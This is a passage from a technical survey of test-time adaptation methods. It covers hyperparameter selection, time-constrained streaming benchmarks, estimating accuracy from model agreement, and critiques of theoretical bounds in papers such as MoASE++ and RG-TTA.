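Each signal failed for methods that train on it. Tent and EATA minimise entropy, so the settings with the lowest entropy were those that had made the model collapse. Consistency failed in the same way for AdaContrast. MEMO was the least sensitive to the choice but was about ten times slower than the other methods.

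EATA performed best when all the test labels were available for tuning, but it did worse than the frozen model when its settings came from another benchmark. Good settings were harder to choose for longer streams. With settings chosen on ImageNet-C, Tent was 59.6% accurate on CIFAR-100-C, close to the 60.2% it reached with the best settings. When the images were repeated ten times, its accuracy fell to 28.7% with settings chosen the same way, while the best settings still gave 60.4%.

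Adaptation isn't always worthwhile, even when it is well tuned. On DomainNet-126, where the visual style changes, the frozen model was 54.7% accurate. Six of the seven adaptation methods were less accurate than this, even when tuned using all the test labels. One likely reason is that several of them recompute normalisation statistics on batches of only ten images, and lowering the learning rate doesn't undo that.

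A hundred labels were usually enough to choose settings within one point of the best accuracy, which is much better than the theory guarantees. With 16 candidates and 100 random labels, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that each accuracy estimate is within 18 points of the true value, at 95% confidence. That bound covers the worst case. The choice was easier here because the candidates made many of the same errors and some differed greatly in accuracy. The procedure also runs every candidate before choosing, which Jhawar and Wang point out gives it more information than a selector that must choose before adapting.

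Some recent papers still use separate settings for each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues set the teacher's averaging rate to 0.999 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.998 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.995 on ImageNet-C, and also vary the temperature and loss weight. Yang and colleagues tune competing methods on the first combination of dataset and domain and then fix the settings, which is closer to deployment conditions.

The problem extends beyond these image classifiers. In medical image segmentation, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) finds that entropy and consistency are unstable guides across medical centres. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on image-and-text models for duplicated baseline results, limited metrics and inconsistent settings.

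### Batch composition and time limits

The mix of classes in a batch can also determine which method scores best. LAME adjusts the model's outputs without changing its weights, and its designers intended it for streams in which related inputs arrive together. Sreeram and colleagues drew batches at random, and LAME did worse than the frozen model in all 240 of their timed tests. Neither this result nor a good result on correlated batches would be enough to judge LAME in general. Other methods' results changed similarly in the order-reversal experiments described earlier.

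Most benchmarks also supply the next batch only after the model has finished updating on the current one. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani et al., 2023) instead gave slower methods fewer inputs to adapt on, and under that protocol SHOT (2020) outperformed SAR (2023).

In the strictest streaming test by Sreeram and colleagues, a batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, just long enough for the frozen model to process it. A method that was still updating when a batch arrived missed that batch and scored zero on it. ETA is EATA without the penalty on changing important weights. CMF was the most accurate method overall when there was no time limit.

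| Method | Accuracy without a time limit | Batches processed in time | Accuracy with missed batches counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.7% | 97% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 41% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 41% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 25% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 44.1% | 21% | 7.8% |

Almost all the extra time came from computing gradients after the predictions, which added 56 milliseconds per batch for Tent and 119 for CMF. Across all 240 timed tests, which included looser limits and other kinds of time pressure, CMF came first in 29 and did worse than the frozen model in 79.

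In another test, each method had one extra second to adapt and then had to stop. All but one of the gradient-based methods then fell to 0.1% accuracy, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics that the methods had accumulated from too few batches. SHOT, which kept the source statistics, remained 32.2% accurate. Stopping adaptation therefore does not necessarily restore the frozen model.

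The theorems in earlier sections are stated in terms of batches or updates, not seconds. CMF takes about 160 milliseconds per batch, so in the strictest test four batches arrive for each one it processes. If a domain drifts by 0.3 of the margin per batch, it moves 1.2 margins between updates. The one-step proof for gradual self-training requires the domain to move less than one margin between updates, so at this drift rate it would cover a method that updates on every batch, but not CMF.

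### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An operator could avoid some of these problems by estimating accuracy on the stream itself, for example by checking how often different models agree. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that, across many shifts, models' source and target accuracies fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The rates at which pairs of models agree on the source and target also fall close to a line, usually the same one.

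The agreement line needs no labels, so an operator can fit it and then use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. The fit normally uses the inverse normal distribution function $\Phi^{-1}$ to straighten the pattern:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ taken from the agreement rates. If $a=0.8$ and $b=-0.5$, a model with 95% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 79%.

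Across many models, out-of-distribution accuracy often rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and agreement between pairs of models often follows a similar line. These relationships break down on some shifts, including Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images. Kim and colleagues found that adapting the models first strengthens both relationships, which makes the accuracy estimates based on them more useful for test-time adaptation.

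No theorem guarantees that the two lines match on a new domain. In a two-class problem, reversing the labels would leave the estimate at 79% while the true accuracy fell to 21%. Disagreement sets a lower limit on error. When two models disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong, so two models that disagree on 30% of inputs have an average error of at least 15%. There is no matching upper limit, because models can make the same mistakes.

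Shared mistakes are a particular concern with adaptation because two models can collapse onto the same class and then agree on every input. Each collapsed model also has low entropy and consistent predictions. Cygert and colleagues found that accuracy on source data was the only signal available without test labels that clearly separated collapsed models from usable ones, though it usually didn't identify the best settings. Measuring it requires labelled source data, which the operator may no longer have.

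### A theorem that does not involve the method

Many papers that propose a method also print a theorem. The theorem in *MoASE++* bounds a classifier's error on a target domain $P_t$ by its source error and two measures of shift:

$$R_{P_t}(h)\le R_{P_0}(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_t)+\min\big\{\mathbb E_{P_0}|f_0-f_t|,\ \mathbb E_{P_t}|f_0-f_t|\big\}.$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the inputs, and $f_0$ and $f_t$ are the correct labelling functions. The bound holds for every classifier $h$ and does not depend on how MoASE++ updates the network. As with the earlier two-domain bound, updating the model can hardly tighten it. The bound is also vacuous for severe corruptions, because clean and very noisy photographs are easy to tell apart, so their TV distance is close to 1.

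Zhang and colleagues connect the theorem to their method by measuring the distance between domains in the network's features, and this distance falls during adaptation. But changing the features also changes the labelling functions that act on them, so the distance could be zero while every prediction was wrong, as in the earlier example of rotating clusters.

They also replace total variation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be much smaller. If a binary feature equals 1 with probability 0.6 in one domain and 0.4 in the other, the total variation distance is 0.20 but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.02. Using the divergence in the bound would make it 18 points too low.

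The theorem compares two complete distributions and applies to any classifier, including one trained on correlated batches. It makes no sampling assumptions that a stream could violate, but for the same reason it can't show that learning from the stream reduces error. The measured gains of MoASE++ are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

### A theorem that includes the update steps

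*RG-TTA* (Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) analyses time-series forecasting. Its system compares each new batch with stored earlier ones, adjusts the learning rate according to their similarity, and sometimes reloads an old version of the model. It trains on the true values that follow each forecast, so it doesn't address the unlabelled streams considered here.

Their first theorem does depend on the update. It assumes a strongly convex and smooth loss for the final layer. After $K$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$ from parameters $\phi_0$, the distance to the best parameters $\phi^*$ satisfies

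$$\|\phi_K-\phi^*\|\le\rho^K\|\phi_0-\phi^*\|, \qquad \rho=1-\frac{2\mu\alpha}{1+\mu\alpha}.$$

The printed convergence rate is too fast. For the loss $\tfrac12(\phi-\phi^*)^2$, where $\mu=1$, a step of size 0.5 halves the distance to $\phi^*$, but the formula gives a reduction to a third. The result holds with $\rho=1-\mu\alpha$ for small enough steps.

The larger gap is that a high similarity score does not guarantee the starting point the theory assumes. Kumar and colleagues assume that if a stored batch has similarity $s$ to the new one, its model starts within $(1-s)D_{\max}$ of the best parameters, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible starting distance. The similarity score uses the distribution of values and summaries such as the correlation between neighbouring values. Suppose one series rises slowly and drops suddenly, and another is the same series in reverse. Both have the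 same values and the same correlation between neighbours, so $s=1$. The assumption then implies that a model trained on the first series already has the best parameters for the second, but that model predicts slow rises where the second has slow falls.

In practice, the system also uses the true values to check the loss before reloading a stored model, whose loss must be at least 30% lower than the current model's. By the paper's inequality, this ensures that the stored parameters are closer to the best ones only if the loss is almost equally curved in all directions, with a ratio of largest to smallest curvature below $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$.

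Another theorem bounds the gap between training and true loss when the system updates only the final layer. It requires independent samples, but forecasting windows overlap. A batch of 750 values contains only seven non-overlapping stretches of 96 values, the shortest forecast length in the experiments. For a loss between 0 and 1, one term of the 95% bound is 0.17 with 600 independent samples and 1.54 with seven. The effective number of independent samples is somewhere between the two. All six methods in the main comparison update only the final layer, so this theorem can't explain why one beats another.

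The experiments explain RG-TTA's gains better than the theory does. RG-TTA had 5.7% lower average squared error than ordinary updating with a fixed number of steps. On electricity datasets, where it did well, it reloaded a stored model on only 2–7% of batches. It never reloaded one on a synthetic series with recurring patterns, yet versions of the method won every comparison on that series. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the changing learning rate and early stopping. They describe their theory as a design rationale, not a precise prediction of performance. All six methods update the model, so these comparisons don't show whether updating beats leaving the model frozen.

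Yang and colleagues analyse TALOR's correction. The method separates features that strongly affect the final layer's output from those that affect it weakly. It uses the weak features to predict the effect of the shift on the strong ones, then subtracts the predicted effect. If the weak features are uncorrelated with the class information in the strong ones, the prediction is too, so subtracting it leaves that information in place. Testing this assumption can make the theoretical result more useful.

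They tested this assumption on pairs of clean and corrupted images by comparing the weak features' covariance with the change caused by the corruption to their covariance with the clean strong features. The ratio should be close to zero if the assumption holds. It averaged 0.23 over 15 corruptions and was highest for brightness, at 0.54, so the assumption is weakest there. TALOR's correction reduced the squared shift in the strong features by 28% on average, but by only 6% for brightness. The analysis concerns features and doesn't bound the error rate.
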